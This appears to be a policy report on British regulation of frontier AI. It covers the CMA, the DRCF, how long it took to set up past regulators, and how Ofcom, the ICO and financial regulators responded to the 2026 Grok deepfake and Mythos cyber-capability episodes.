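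The decision of 3 June 2026 is the nearest the CMA has come to regulating how a company develops a model. Google must let news publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews and out of the training of its models, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* (2026). When Google uses their work in an AI answer, it must credit them with a visible link. The council represents copyright owners and would have liked more. The decision shows that the CMA can impose a detailed technical rule on a leading frontier AI developer. But the rule exists to give publishers a fairer deal, and the CMA will learn very little from enforcing it about what Google's models can do.

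The CMA started looking at developers more broadly in May 2023, when it opened a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In its first report that September, it proposed principles for a healthy market, including access to the inputs that developers need and a choice of models for customers. The CMA was more worried by its April 2024 update, in which it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. It feared that these companies could restrict rivals' access to computing power and data, steer customers towards their own models, and use partnerships to neutralise potential competitors.

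The CMA also examined five partnerships under merger law, which applies when one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the business involved is large enough.

| Companies | Date of decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Outside merger law, because Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Within merger law, but cleared because Inflection was a weak competitor |
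| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law, because Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law, because Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law, because Microsoft's existing influence had not become control |

The CMA blocked none of these deals. It was somewhat imaginative in the Inflection case, where it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up's staff as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The OpenAI case is less encouraging, because the CMA took 15 months to decide that it had no merger to investigate.

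The Competition and Markets Authority did not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic further because Anthropic's sales in Britain were too small. A sales threshold is sensible in merger law, since a company with few British customers can do little harm to British competition, but it would be a bad limit for frontier AI oversight because a developer can build a very dangerous model before it has sold much.

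### Whether experience with large firms is enough

Supporters of the CMA can argue that its way of working would suit frontier AI. It studies one company at a time, writes rules for that company and then supervises it closely. It had practised this before the new law, when Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which track people between websites, from its Chrome browser. The change would have improved privacy but might also have favoured Google's own advertising business. The CMA worked with the ICO, accepted binding commitments from Google and spent years checking the company's engineering decisions in more detail than all but a few British officials have done, until Google dropped the plan.

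The CMA's evidence to Parliament offers much less support for the idea. "We are certainly not aiming to regulate AI," Hayter told MPs in 2023, explaining that the CMA looks for particular competition and consumer problems that AI might cause. The CMA took no part in the main sessions at Bletchley Park because they were about frontier safety. Hayter was describing the law as it stood, and Parliament could change the CMA's purpose, but an agency that wanted the work would probably have answered differently or at least asked for more powers. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, pressed Hayter several times on gaps in the digital markets bill and complained of "a kind of sluggishness". Hayter named one gap, the lack of a power to investigate algorithms in ordinary competition and consumer cases.

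Adding safety to the CMA's objectives would also create conflicts that Ofcom would mostly avoid. The CMA favours open-weight models because a new company can build on them without paying to train its own. A safety regulator might want to delay or prevent the release of the most capable open-weight models. Hayter said it was for the government to settle that question, but if the CMA also regulated safety, its board would often have to settle it.

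A second conflict could arise if two developers agreed to delay their newest models until they had fixed a shared weakness. A safety regulator might welcome this, while a competition official would see rivals agreeing to hold back products. If the CMA weighed both concerns, the companies would at least get a single answer. But its staff, precedents and training would all favour competition, and research on agencies with several goals suggests that it would usually put competition ahead of safety, the newer and less measurable goal.

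The CMA also has difficulty with pay because it is tied to civil service salaries. Hayter estimated that its budget would have to grow tenfold to match technology companies. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the same hearing that Ofcom did not pay much more than the civil service but had some flexibility.

The government has been pushing the CMA to do more for economic growth. In January 2025, ministers replaced its chair with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. That May they issued a strategic steer, a non-binding statement of priorities, asking the CMA to support growth and investment and to act faster and more predictably. The clearest change has been in mergers, where the CMA cut its target for the talks before a formal review from 65 working days to 40 and promised to clear simple cases in 25 working days instead of 35.

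The CMA still designated Google and Apple five months after the steer, and imposed rules on Google in 2026. But ministers have shown how quickly they can change its leadership and priorities, and a frontier regulator would sometimes have to delay a product that ministers wanted. Ofcom is also exposed to this pressure, because since 2024 it has had a legal duty to consider growth. On balance, the CMA's experience with a few large firms is a good reason to copy its methods and bring in its staff on secondment. That experience does not outweigh the problem with the CMA's objective, which would need rewriting and would still conflict with safety in some of the most important cases.

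### What the DRCF is in law

The CMA, Ofcom and the ICO founded the DRCF in mid-2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), the DRCF is neither a statutory nor an incorporated body. It has no legal personality, so it cannot employ people or sign contracts in its own name. The members employ its staff. In October 2023 the central team had about 18 people, and the members lent others for particular projects.

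The four chief executives must agree unanimously on the forum's strategy, annual workplan and budget, and the members normally split the cost equally. These agreements cannot compel a member to act. Any member can leave by giving notice of three months or until the end of the current workplan, whichever is longer. The members can also jointly close the forum without asking Parliament.

New members also need unanimous approval. Clark called this "a kind of private members club" and asked why the medicines regulator did not belong, given how much AI is used in healthcare. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, replied that no regulator had been "knocking down the door" and that a larger group would have less in common. His answer is a reasonable defence of a forum for digital regulators, but it is less reassuring if the government expects the forum to coordinate its whole approach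 to AI, since an AI company may have to deal with around 30 regulators.

### The AI and Digital Hub

Between April 2024 and March 2025, the DRCF ran a pilot advice service called the AI and Digital Hub. Computer Weekly reported that it had almost £2 million of government funding. Companies could ask for free advice about a new product if it used AI or digital technology, offered some public benefit and concerned at least two of the four regulators. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, and every regulator involved had to approve it. The advice was informal and did not bind anyone.

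The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the pilot's results. The hub received 30 applications, mostly from small companies. It answered nine in full and gave partial help with eleven, while the other ten did not qualify or went no further. The DRCF had aimed to answer accepted questions within eight weeks but took between 93 and 169 days, up to three times as long. The pilot cost £1.27 million, including setup, marketing and evaluation, or about £63,000 for each company it helped. The hub also published eight anonymous case studies for other companies to use.

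The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services evaluated the pilot for the DRCF and was fairly positive. Users told it that they understood the rules better and felt more confident about growing, and one company made Britain a priority market as a result. The evaluators recommended continuing the service on a slightly larger scale. Their evidence was mostly interviews, documents and feedback from a small group who had chosen to apply, so it is stronger evidence that users liked the service than that it was worth the money.

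Several causes of delay would matter less with frontier developers. For example, some applicants did not know enough about regulation to frame a question, but a company with a large legal department is unlikely to have that problem. The regulators' different approval procedures and attitudes to risk would remain. The hub was not designed for emergencies, and its staff found ways to work faster during the year, such as sharing drafts earlier. Even so, if regulators need three months to agree on informal advice to a small business, they should not have to agree unanimously before anyone can stop a dangerous release.

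### Work on AI agents

In October 2025, the DRCF replaced the pilot with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which focuses on one subject at a time and relies more on group discussions than on answering individual questions. Its first subject was AI agents. The DRCF asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

*Key Takeaways from the DRCF Thematic Innovation Hub first series* (Jones, 2026) summarises what companies told the regulators. AI agents act much faster than people can check them, so one suggestion was to release new abilities in stages and monitor them live. An agent's permission can also become unclear when it keeps working after the original request, and companies proposed that permission should expire once the task is done. They also worried about relying on a few model providers, whose failures could spread to everyone who builds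 on their models.

In March 2026 the DRCF published a longer study, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which opens with a warning that readers should not take it as any member's present or future policy. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* (2026) explains that one agent can raise questions of data protection, competition, finance and online safety at the same time, exposing gaps between regulators that each cover one field. All four members nevertheless agreed that existing law applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*.

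Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) praises the study's account of the risks but finds that its remedies amount to little more than research and further discussion. The law firm also sees a tension between describing new kinds of harm and insisting that existing legal frameworks are adequate. The criticism is fair, although the DRCF could hardly have done much more. It cannot make rules, and four regulators that must all approve a document are unlikely to say in it that one of them lacks the powers it needs. According to the IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*, the organisations the DRCF consulted preferred clearer guidance on how current rules apply and how the regulators would coordinate, rather than a new law on agents.

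The DRCF's plans for 2026–27, published in April, include research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate the members' studies (DRCF, 2026). The regulators have also been learning to use generative AI themselves, working together on how to govern and test the tools and use them to detect harm to consumers, according to *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026). This work should make them better at regulating AI products, but it does not include testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

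### The proposal for a statutory board

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021) recommended turning the voluntary DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair. The board would answer to Parliament and could resolve conflicts by directing its members. The regulators would also have legal duties to consult one another and could share their powers.

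The committee mainly argued that regulators with different purposes will sometimes want opposite things from the same company. Strong encryption, for example, protects users' privacy but makes it harder to find people who abuse children. If regulators had no way to settle such disputes, companies could play one off against another. Witnesses also warned that a voluntary forum could be dissolved with little notice, and the committee heard concern that the DRCF answered to Parliament only through its individual members. The committee did not want to solve these problems by merging regulators, because it feared that a single regulator could become "unwieldy or unmanageable". The same warning applies to Ofcom if its remit keeps growing.

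In March 2022, the government refused to create a board with power over regulators. It argued that such a board would "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability", and that ministers and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' duties (House of Lords Library, 2022). In July, Lord Parkinson, a minister, added that a statutory body would be slower and would complicate regulation while the regulators' roles were still changing (Hansard, *Digital Regulation*, 2022). The government instead offered narrower measures, such as making the Digital Markets Unit consult other regulators and allowing Ofcom to share more information with them.

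The DRCF started work quickly because it needed no Act, and the cookie case suggests that regulators can reconcile privacy and competition without anyone directing them. But Google's plan unfolded over years, which gave them plenty of time to talk. The government's answer also relies on ministers and Parliament to resolve disputes, and they took years to pass the laws that created the overlaps. Lord Holmes's proposal for an AI Authority keeps the idea of a coordinating body.

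The more basic problem for frontier AI is that a Digital Regulation Board would have directed regulators, none of which has a general duty to oversee frontier developers. The board could have told Ofcom and the ICO to cooperate over an AI agent that leaked personal data, but not to test an unreleased model, because its power to direct regulators would not have given them new powers over companies.

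### What the DRCF could contribute

The DRCF could still be useful under any arrangement Parliament might choose. Its members could agree in advance who would lead when an AI agent caused several kinds of harm at once. They could write common definitions for incident reports and issue joint guidance, as they did in effect with their letter on personal AI agents in November 2026. They could also pool engineers, who are scarce at all four regulators. In 2021 they were already considering joint recruitment and shared offices. Each engineer would still need a contract with one of the four, and could use legal powers only on behalf of a regulator that held those powers.

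AISI could not become a full member of the DRCF under the present rules, because membership is open only to independent public bodies with statutory powers to regulate digital services. The rules allow the DRCF to work with outside experts on individual projects, so AISI could help the four regulators understand an agent's weaknesses without joining. However, its confidentiality agreements with developers would limit what it could tell them.

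The DRCF would need an Act of Parliament before it could compel access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The Act would have to give it legal personality, powers over companies, a budget that no member could veto and a board answerable for its decisions. This would in effect create a new body, and would take much of the time needed to set one up. Kate Jones, the forum's chief executive, told MPs in 2023 that it should not become "a sort of AI super-regulator". If Parliament created a separate frontier regulator instead, that regulator could apply to join the DRCF, but any of the four existing members could turn it down.

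## Setting up new regulators and enlarging old ones in Britain

Supporters of using an existing regulator expect oversight to start sooner than it would under a new one. Britain has created or enlarged enough regulators since 2000 to allow a rough check. Three of the six cases below are new bodies: Ofcom itself, the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) and the Independent Football Regulator. In the other three, an existing regulator took on a new regime. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, housed the Building Safety Regulator, Ofcom took on online safety, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took on digital markets.

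### Six timetables

Ofcom replaced five bodies in 2003, including the Independent Television Commission and the Office of Telecommunications, according to Public Finance's *Ofcom shows how mergers should work* (2006). The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) explains that ministers merged them because broadcasting, telecoms and the internet were converging. Among newer regulators, the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) checks whether public authorities obey environmental law, a job the European Commission did before Brexit. The football regulator oversees the owners and finances of clubs in the top five divisions of the English men's game. The Building Safety Regulator approves the design and construction of high-rise homes in England.

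For each case, the first table gives the date when ministers announced the function and the dates of the main Act, the first duty the regulator could enforce and the start of the main duty. The main duty is the central requirement of the regime, such as the requirement for a football club to have a licence.

| Regime | Route | Announcement | Bill enters Parliament | Act | First enforceable duty | Main duty |
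|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | New body, by merger | December 2000 | November 2002 | July 2003 | December 2003 | December 2003 |
| OEP | New body | November 2017 | October 2019 | November 2021 | January 2022 | January 2022 |
| Football | New body | April 2022 | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | August 2027 (planned) |
| Building safety | Inside HSE | June 2019 | July 2021 | April 2022 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
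| Online safety | Inside Ofcom | April 2019 | March 2022 | October 2023 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Digital markets | Inside the CMA | November 2020 | April 2023 | May 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |

The second table turns those dates into months.

| Regime | Announcement to Act | Bill to Act | Act to first duty | Act to main duty | Total setup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 31 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 36 |
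| OEP | 48 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Football | 39 | 9 | 5 | 25 | 44 |
| Building safety | 34 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 52 |
| Online safety | 54 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 69 |
| Digital markets | 42 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 59 |

The new bodies could begin some enforcement two to five months after their Acts passed, while the existing regulators needed 15 to 18 months. But the new bodies mostly had easier first duties. Ofcom inherited the staff, licences and rulebooks of five working regulators. The OEP supervises public authorities, so it didn't have to write codes for thousands of companies before it could act.

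The football regulator's first powers were also narrow. From 12 December 2025, it could intervene against unsuitable club owners, according to Sky Sports' *Independent Football Regulator ready to finally act against rogue owners*. New owners did not need its prior approval until 5 May 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Football Governance Act 2025* (2026). A stricter count, ending on that date, would give ten months instead of five. Clubs will need a licence to compete only from the 2027/28 season, according to Lewis Silkin's *The IFR licensing regime* (2026).

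Four of the six regimes (football, building safety, online safety and digital markets) required companies or clubs to meet detailed new rules. They took between 17 and 25 months to get from the Act to the main duty, and the one new body among them took as long as the slowest existing regulator. The kind of duty seems to explain more of the wait than the choice of regulator does.

Choosing an existing regulator did not noticeably shorten the wait for a law. Ministers and Parliament took 31 to 48 months to legislate for new regulators and 34 to 54 months to legislate for enlarging existing ones.

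### Starting work before the law is complete

Most of these regulators began work before they had their full powers. One method is to pass a short preliminary Act. The Office of Communications Act 2002, passed that March, created Ofcom to prepare for the powers it would receive later. This gave Ofcom 21 months to appoint leaders and plan the merger while Parliament considered the much longer Communications Act.

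Ministers can also set up a shadow body, as they considered doing for online safety. They created the Shadow Football Regulator in 2024, according to Sky Sports' *Independent Football Regulator to begin work this year*. It continued after the first football bill fell at the July 2024 general election, and was already talking to clubs and fans by the time the Act passed.

The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) was meant to be working by January 2021, but the pandemic and Brexit delayed the bill to create it (edie's *UK's post-Brexit environmental watchdog officially formed*). Ministers therefore launched an interim OEP in July 2021. It could assess the government's progress on its environmental plan and draft an enforcement policy, and its leaders were to become the statutory board once the bill passed (Defra's *Interim Office for Environmental Protection launches* (2021)). The OEP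 received its powers on 24 January 2022 and began consulting on its enforcement policy the next day (Francis Taylor Building's *Office for Environmental Protection* (2022)), so it could take action against public authorities before it had settled how it would choose its cases.

A third method is to give the future regulator a smaller job under existing law. In 2021, before Parliament had passed the Building Safety Act, councils began sending plans for high-rise homes to HSE for its views on fire safety. HSE objected to or commented on about 57% of the plans at first and about 17% four years later, which suggests that developers learned what it expected.

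All three methods could work for frontier AI. A short Act could create the regulator while ministers were still arguing about its powers. The cyber security bill or section 216A of the Online Safety Act could give the regulator some early work. AISI already does much of the technical preparation that a shadow body would do, so a shadow AI regulator would mainly need lawyers, investigators and people who can draft codes.

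### The Building Safety Regulator inside HSE

The Building Safety Regulator is the clearest British example of a new safety regime placed inside an existing regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but ministers took it out within four years of the Building Safety Act. It followed the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. In 2018, Dame Judith Hackitt's review recommended a new regulator for higher-risk residential buildings, as Specification Online's *Inquiry launched into work of Building Safety Regulator* (2025) recounts. In January 2020, Robert Jenrick, then housing secretary, decided to put it inside HSE, citing HSE's record of working with industry to improve safety. He also wanted a shadow regulator to start immediately.

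HSE gave the regulator a useful start but could not supply much of what it needed. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Philip White, who led the regulator until August 2025, described beginning with a "blank piece of paper". The regulator grew to nearly 400 people, including HSE staff who provided finance, legal and recruitment support. But the law was untested, and ministers finished some of the secondary legislation late, so White's team had to design services without knowing the final rules.

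The worst delays came at gateway 2, where developers need the regulator's approval before they start building. The law allows 12 weeks for a decision on a new building. In October 2025, Andy Roe, who chaired the regulator's shadow board, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the median decision took 43 weeks, and 48 in London. The committee called the delays "unacceptable", according to FPA's *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*.

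Much of the delay came from how the regulator obtained its experts. For each application, it assembled a team that usually included a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer, many of them borrowed from councils, fire services or private firms. Assembling the team took six weeks, half the time the law allowed for the whole decision. The borrowed experts also had other work, and the regulator could not tell their employers to put its cases first. Only about 450 practising inspectors in the country were qualified to assess the most complex buildings.

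Developers contributed to the delays too. About 40% of applications failed the first check because basic documents were missing, although a better regulator might have explained its requirements sooner. Early in 2024, two building control providers stopped offering the service, and 50 projects, some of them already finished, passed to the regulator without any of the earlier assessments.

It would be unfair to blame HSE for most of this. It used borrowed experts because it wanted local councils and fire services to take part in the reforms. A new body might well have made the same choice, and would have faced the same shortage of inspectors. HSE's strict separation of assessors from designers made it hard to settle a simple question by telephone, but HSE adopted it in response to criticism that earlier regulators had acted like the industry's consultants.

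HSE is partly to blame, mainly because the regulator changed course slowly. Managers noticed early in 2024 that applications were taking far more work than they had assumed, and that summer they decided to hire many more people. Civil service recruitment took six months, and the new staff took another three to make a difference. Monthly decisions rose from about 50 to 209 in August 2025, but the regulator only began bringing its experts in-house that month. Until then it was one division of HSE and, as Roe described it, one item on the HSE board's agenda. A board with no other responsibilities might have acted sooner.

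The Building Safety Regulator improved before it left HSE, so separation cannot explain the first improvement. A minister told peers that by December 2025 the regulator had cut decision times for approved new buildings by at least 20 weeks from a peak of 38 (Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025)). New leadership may have helped, since ministers had appointed Roe and a new chief executive that summer with the move in mind.

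The move took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026), seven months after ministers announced it. They did not need another Act because the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 already let them replace HSE. The Lords committee had just warned that reorganisation could distract the regulator, and advised ministers to wait until it was meeting its deadlines before merging it into a single construction regulator. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative peer, thought the same advice applied to the January move. Ministers went ahead because they wanted a board concerned only with building safety and more directly accountable to them. That June, the peer opening a debate on the committee's report said its concerns were "still very relevant", according to Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator*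 (2026).

Ofcom could run into the gateway 2 problem under a split arrangement. If it needed AISI's testers to assess a model, it would depend on specialists who reported to another body and had other urgent work. A legal deadline would help little unless the law also set whose tests took priority. A narrow stop power would be safer in this respect than requiring approval for every model, because a shortage of testers would not automatically delay every release.

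The transfer power would be worth copying. Parliament could give oversight of frontier AI to Ofcom and let ministers move it to a new body later by regulations. Enforcement could then begin without permanently settling which body should regulate, though specialists might be reluctant to join a division they expected to be reorganised.

### Ofcom's duties since 2003

Ofcom is also the best British case for studying mandate creep, because Parliament and ministers have kept adding to its work for more than 20 years. The table leaves out minor duties.

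| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | Television, radio, telecoms and radio spectrum, the original remit |
| 2010 | Video-on-demand services, at first through a separate industry body |
| October 2011 | Post |
| April 2017 | The BBC |
| May 2018 | Cyber security of digital infrastructure |
| November 2020 | Video-sharing platforms, since absorbed into online safety |
| October 2022 | New telecoms security rules |
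| October 2023 | Online safety |
| May 2024 | Large streaming services and the prominence of public service channels on smart televisions, under the Media Act |

The cyber security bill would add data centres.

In 2010 Ofcom spent about £122 million a year, 27% less than the bodies it replaced had spent, according to The Register's *Ofcom fails comms test* (2010). By spring 2020, after it had taken on regulation of post and the BBC, it had almost 960 staff. Online safety was a much larger addition, with 346 people working on it by March 2023. At that time Ofcom expected to spend £66 million on online safety in 2024–25, more than half of its total spending in 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

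It is hard to tell whether Ofcom's older duties suffered, partly because nobody measured them well at the start. In 2006 the auditors criticised the lack of measures for judging whether the merger had worked. In 2010 they found that Ofcom did not publish how it measured its own success, so they could not assess whether it was meeting its objectives. As a result, there is no good baseline for judging whether its work on radio, for example, has declined.

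Post is easier to check because Royal Mail has delivery targets. Ofcom fined the company £5.6 million in 2023, £10.5 million in 2024 and £21 million in 2025 for missing them. It evidently did not neglect post in those years, even though online safety was taking up more and more of its staff. But the fines did not fix the service. Royal Mail delivered about 77% of first-class letters on time in 2024–25, against a target of 93%.

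Ofcom's work on post is only modest reassurance about mandate creep. The multitask theory predicts that a busy regulator will protect the duties whose results people can see, and late post is easy to notice. Neglect would be more likely in an area like telecoms security, where a weak inspection might have no visible effect for years. Frontier AI oversight has the same problem, so the postal work is weak evidence of how Ofcom would treat AI. The Building Safety Regulator, whose board was also responsible for HSE's much larger duties, is a more relevant warning.

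### The policy of having fewer regulators

Since March 2025, governments have said they want fewer regulators. The Starmer government's action plan that month aimed to cut their number and simplify the duties of those that remained, according to ICAEW's *Chancellor promises ‘radical shake-up’ of regulation* (2025). By May, ministers were reviewing every arm's-length body (a public body that operates at some distance from ministers), with the presumption that each would close, merge or return its work to a department unless someone could justify keeping it (Westminster Brief's *Arms Length Bodies*).

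The October update to the *Regulation Action Plan* (2025) confirmed plans to abolish Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies, and combine the water work of four bodies in a new one. It also described a Fair Work Agency that would bring together existing enforcement of employment rights. These plans reduce the number of regulators partly by creating new ones, so the policy does not rule out a new AI regulator. But a new regulator would be easier to defend if it replaced an existing one, and since there is no frontier AI regulator to replace, the closest option would be to build it out of AISI.

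The same governments kept creating new bodies, so ministers can make an exception for a subject they care about. A minister said in February 2026 that the government had announced ten since July 2024 to deliver its manifesto (Parallel Parliament, *Arms Length Bodies*, 2026). Evans (2026), in *The blob*, put the number set up since 2024 at 15 or more, including the football regulator. Evans works on a Policy Exchange project to shrink this part of the state, and the two counts cover different periods and probably different kinds of body.

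Andy Burnham's government went further in one respect in July 2026, when its statement *Rewiring the State* said ministers would consider moving the work of individual arm's-length bodies to local leaders or departments (Dunton, 2026, *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*). In November, Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, accused earlier governments of avoiding accountability by handing responsibility to "a sprawling web of regulators" (McKeon and Montague, 2026, *Nature quango facing extinction*). Her proposals mainly concern utilities and the environment. In *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises to review whether public bodies' work could move into departments.

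Haigh objects to taking power away from ministers, and giving frontier AI to Ofcom would do that too, even though it would avoid creating a new regulator. The argument fits better with leaving AISI in the Cabinet Office and giving ministers the legal powers, as the AI clause in the cyber security bill appears to do. Ministers could then act quickly in an emergency, but they would also be promoting AI investment while deciding whether to stop a company's product. That is a strong reason to want an independent regulator, whether Ofcom or a new body.

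Existing regulators are also becoming less independent of ministers. The *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) describes a bill that would strengthen regulators' duty to support economic growth and back it with ministerial steers set out in law. Ofcom already has growth goals for broadband, mobile coverage and spectrum. If it took on frontier AI, ministers could set priorities for that work too.

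### When enforcement could begin after a 2027 bill

If ministers changed their minds about legislation and introduced a frontier AI bill in July 2027, it would become law in July 2028, assuming it took 12 months to pass. The six Acts in the comparison took between 8 and 25 months, with a median of 11.

The estimates below assume that the Act itself contains the rules for incident reporting, and that Ofcom or a shadow body prepares while the bill is in Parliament. The table uses the two to five months that the new bodies needed as its estimate for reporting, assuming that a prepared Ofcom could match the fastest of them. Its estimate for testing duties that need detailed rules is based on the 17 to 25 months that the existing regulators needed and the 25 months planned for football licensing. The extra year for a new body with no shadow team is a guess.

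| Duty | Ofcom or another existing regulator | New body with a shadow team | New body without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | September 2028 | September to December 2028 | September to December 2029 |
| Testing models under detailed rules | December 2029 to August 2030 | August 2030 | August 2031 |

With a shadow team, a new body would start at most about eight months later than an existing regulator, and perhaps no later. Without one, it would start at least 12 months later, and possibly 20. Part of the gap in testing arises because football clubs need their licences at the start of a season.

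The time the bill takes to pass through Parliament could easily affect the dates in the table more than the choice of regulator. If the bill passed in 8 months, every date would be four months earlier. If it took 25 months, as the bill that created the OEP did, every date would be 13 months later, and the bill would risk falling at the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. On these estimates, testing duties would begin after that election under any arrangement, so a new government could still cancel or redesign them.

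Six cases are too few to support a more precise conclusion, and they differ in important ways. If the football regulator had started with licensing, the new bodies would look much slower. If ministers had given online safety to a new body, it would still have had to write codes for a huge number of services, and the new bodies would probably look slower still. None of the six regulators had to judge a technology that changed substantially while they were writing their first rules.

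## How existing regulators handled the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 British regulators had to respond to new AI models with the powers they already had. In January, people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real adults and children, and Ofcom had authority over part of what happened. Anthropic's Mythos models then alarmed governments with their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Regulators could warn the organisations that attackers might target. In September Anthropic released a new version of Mythos that AISI had not tested, and no British regulator could make the company submit it for testing.

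### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available through an account on the social network X and as a separate service. In early January, users were asking the account on X for sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and sharing the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks down child abuse imagery, said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to PoliticsHome.

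Ofcom had no warning of its own and reacted to these reports. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that until the investigation Ofcom did not know what Grok had done, and that "it just appeared" (the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). X had been required to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025, and Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether it did so properly. But the Online Safety Act did not require X to show Ofcom the image tool before launching it.

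| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Ofcom contacted X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom asks X to explain how the images spread | 0 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 7 |
| 15 January | X says it has taken steps to stop the Grok account making intimate images of people | 10 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 21 |
| 3 February | The ICO opens an investigation into X and xAI | 29 |
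| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation | 282 |

Ofcom started quickly, sending X legally binding demands for information the week after it opened the case. X announced its changes only three days into the investigation, and Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the case open. It is hard to say how much credit Ofcom deserves, because X was also facing public anger and attention from regulators abroad. The changes were incomplete. Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

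On 3 February, Ofcom said it could investigate how a deepfake spread on X, which is a user-to-user service, but not how the standalone Grok service made an identical one in a private exchange. It could still question xAI and was considering whether to investigate the company's age checks for pornography. Parliament has since given ministers a way to close much of this gap in Ofcom's powers.

The ICO could look further back, at how xAI had built Grok. Its investigation covers whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they put safeguards in place to prevent harmful images. It had grounds to investigate because a deepfake of a real person involves that person's data. Ofcom and the ICO kept in close contact, but each pursued its own case under its own law.

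Nine months into its investigation into X, Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the evidence also revealed that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their owner's age could still see pornography. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without making findings on it, so that it could finish the part about illegal content sooner. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before it can impose a fine.

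Some of this slowness is deliberate, because companies have a right to answer the case against them and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. But the same procedure would be a poor way to contain a fast-moving harm. In January, Ofcom could open an investigation likely to last months, or ask a court to block an entire social network, which it said it was unlikely to do routinely because of the effect on free expression. It had very little between these two options that would take effect within days. The emergency power that Griffiths later suggested to peers would fill that gap on X, but it would not by itself extend the Act to standalone Grok.

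### Mythos and its hacking ability

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, and finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings over fears that somebody could use it to attack the global financial system (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Unlike with Grok, Britain had a public body that could examine the model itself. AISI evaluated the preview's hacking ability and published an assessment. Its wider testing had already found that in 2023 the best models could manage cyber tasks suited to somebody with less than a year's experience, and that by 2025 they could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

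In June, Ofcom (2026) cited both pieces of work in its annual AI strategy. By then it had worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, to brief the industries it regulates, and had written to communications companies about what frontier AI meant for their security. Ofcom was well placed to do this because it knows the telecoms networks and has powers under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to deal with security risks in them, whether or not AI is the cause.

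In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury warned that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They expected the danger to grow as more advanced models arrived, according to the FCA. They wanted firms to be able to prevent, detect and contain attacks that AI had made faster and more disruptive, and to start with governance and strategy (Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026)).

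Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) points out that the statement created no new requirements but indicated how the FCA would apply existing rules on governance and resilience. That gives the statement some force, because a bank that ignored the warning and then lost customers' money to an AI-assisted attack would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

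Point-of-use regulation worked more or less as its supporters intend in this case. AISI supplied the technical judgement, and regulators passed it on to industries they understood, without waiting for a new law. But all the work of reducing the risk fell on the organisations that might be attacked. Anthropic chose to restrict access to Mythos, but neither Ofcom nor the FCA had a general power to make it do so or to make it strengthen the model's safeguards.

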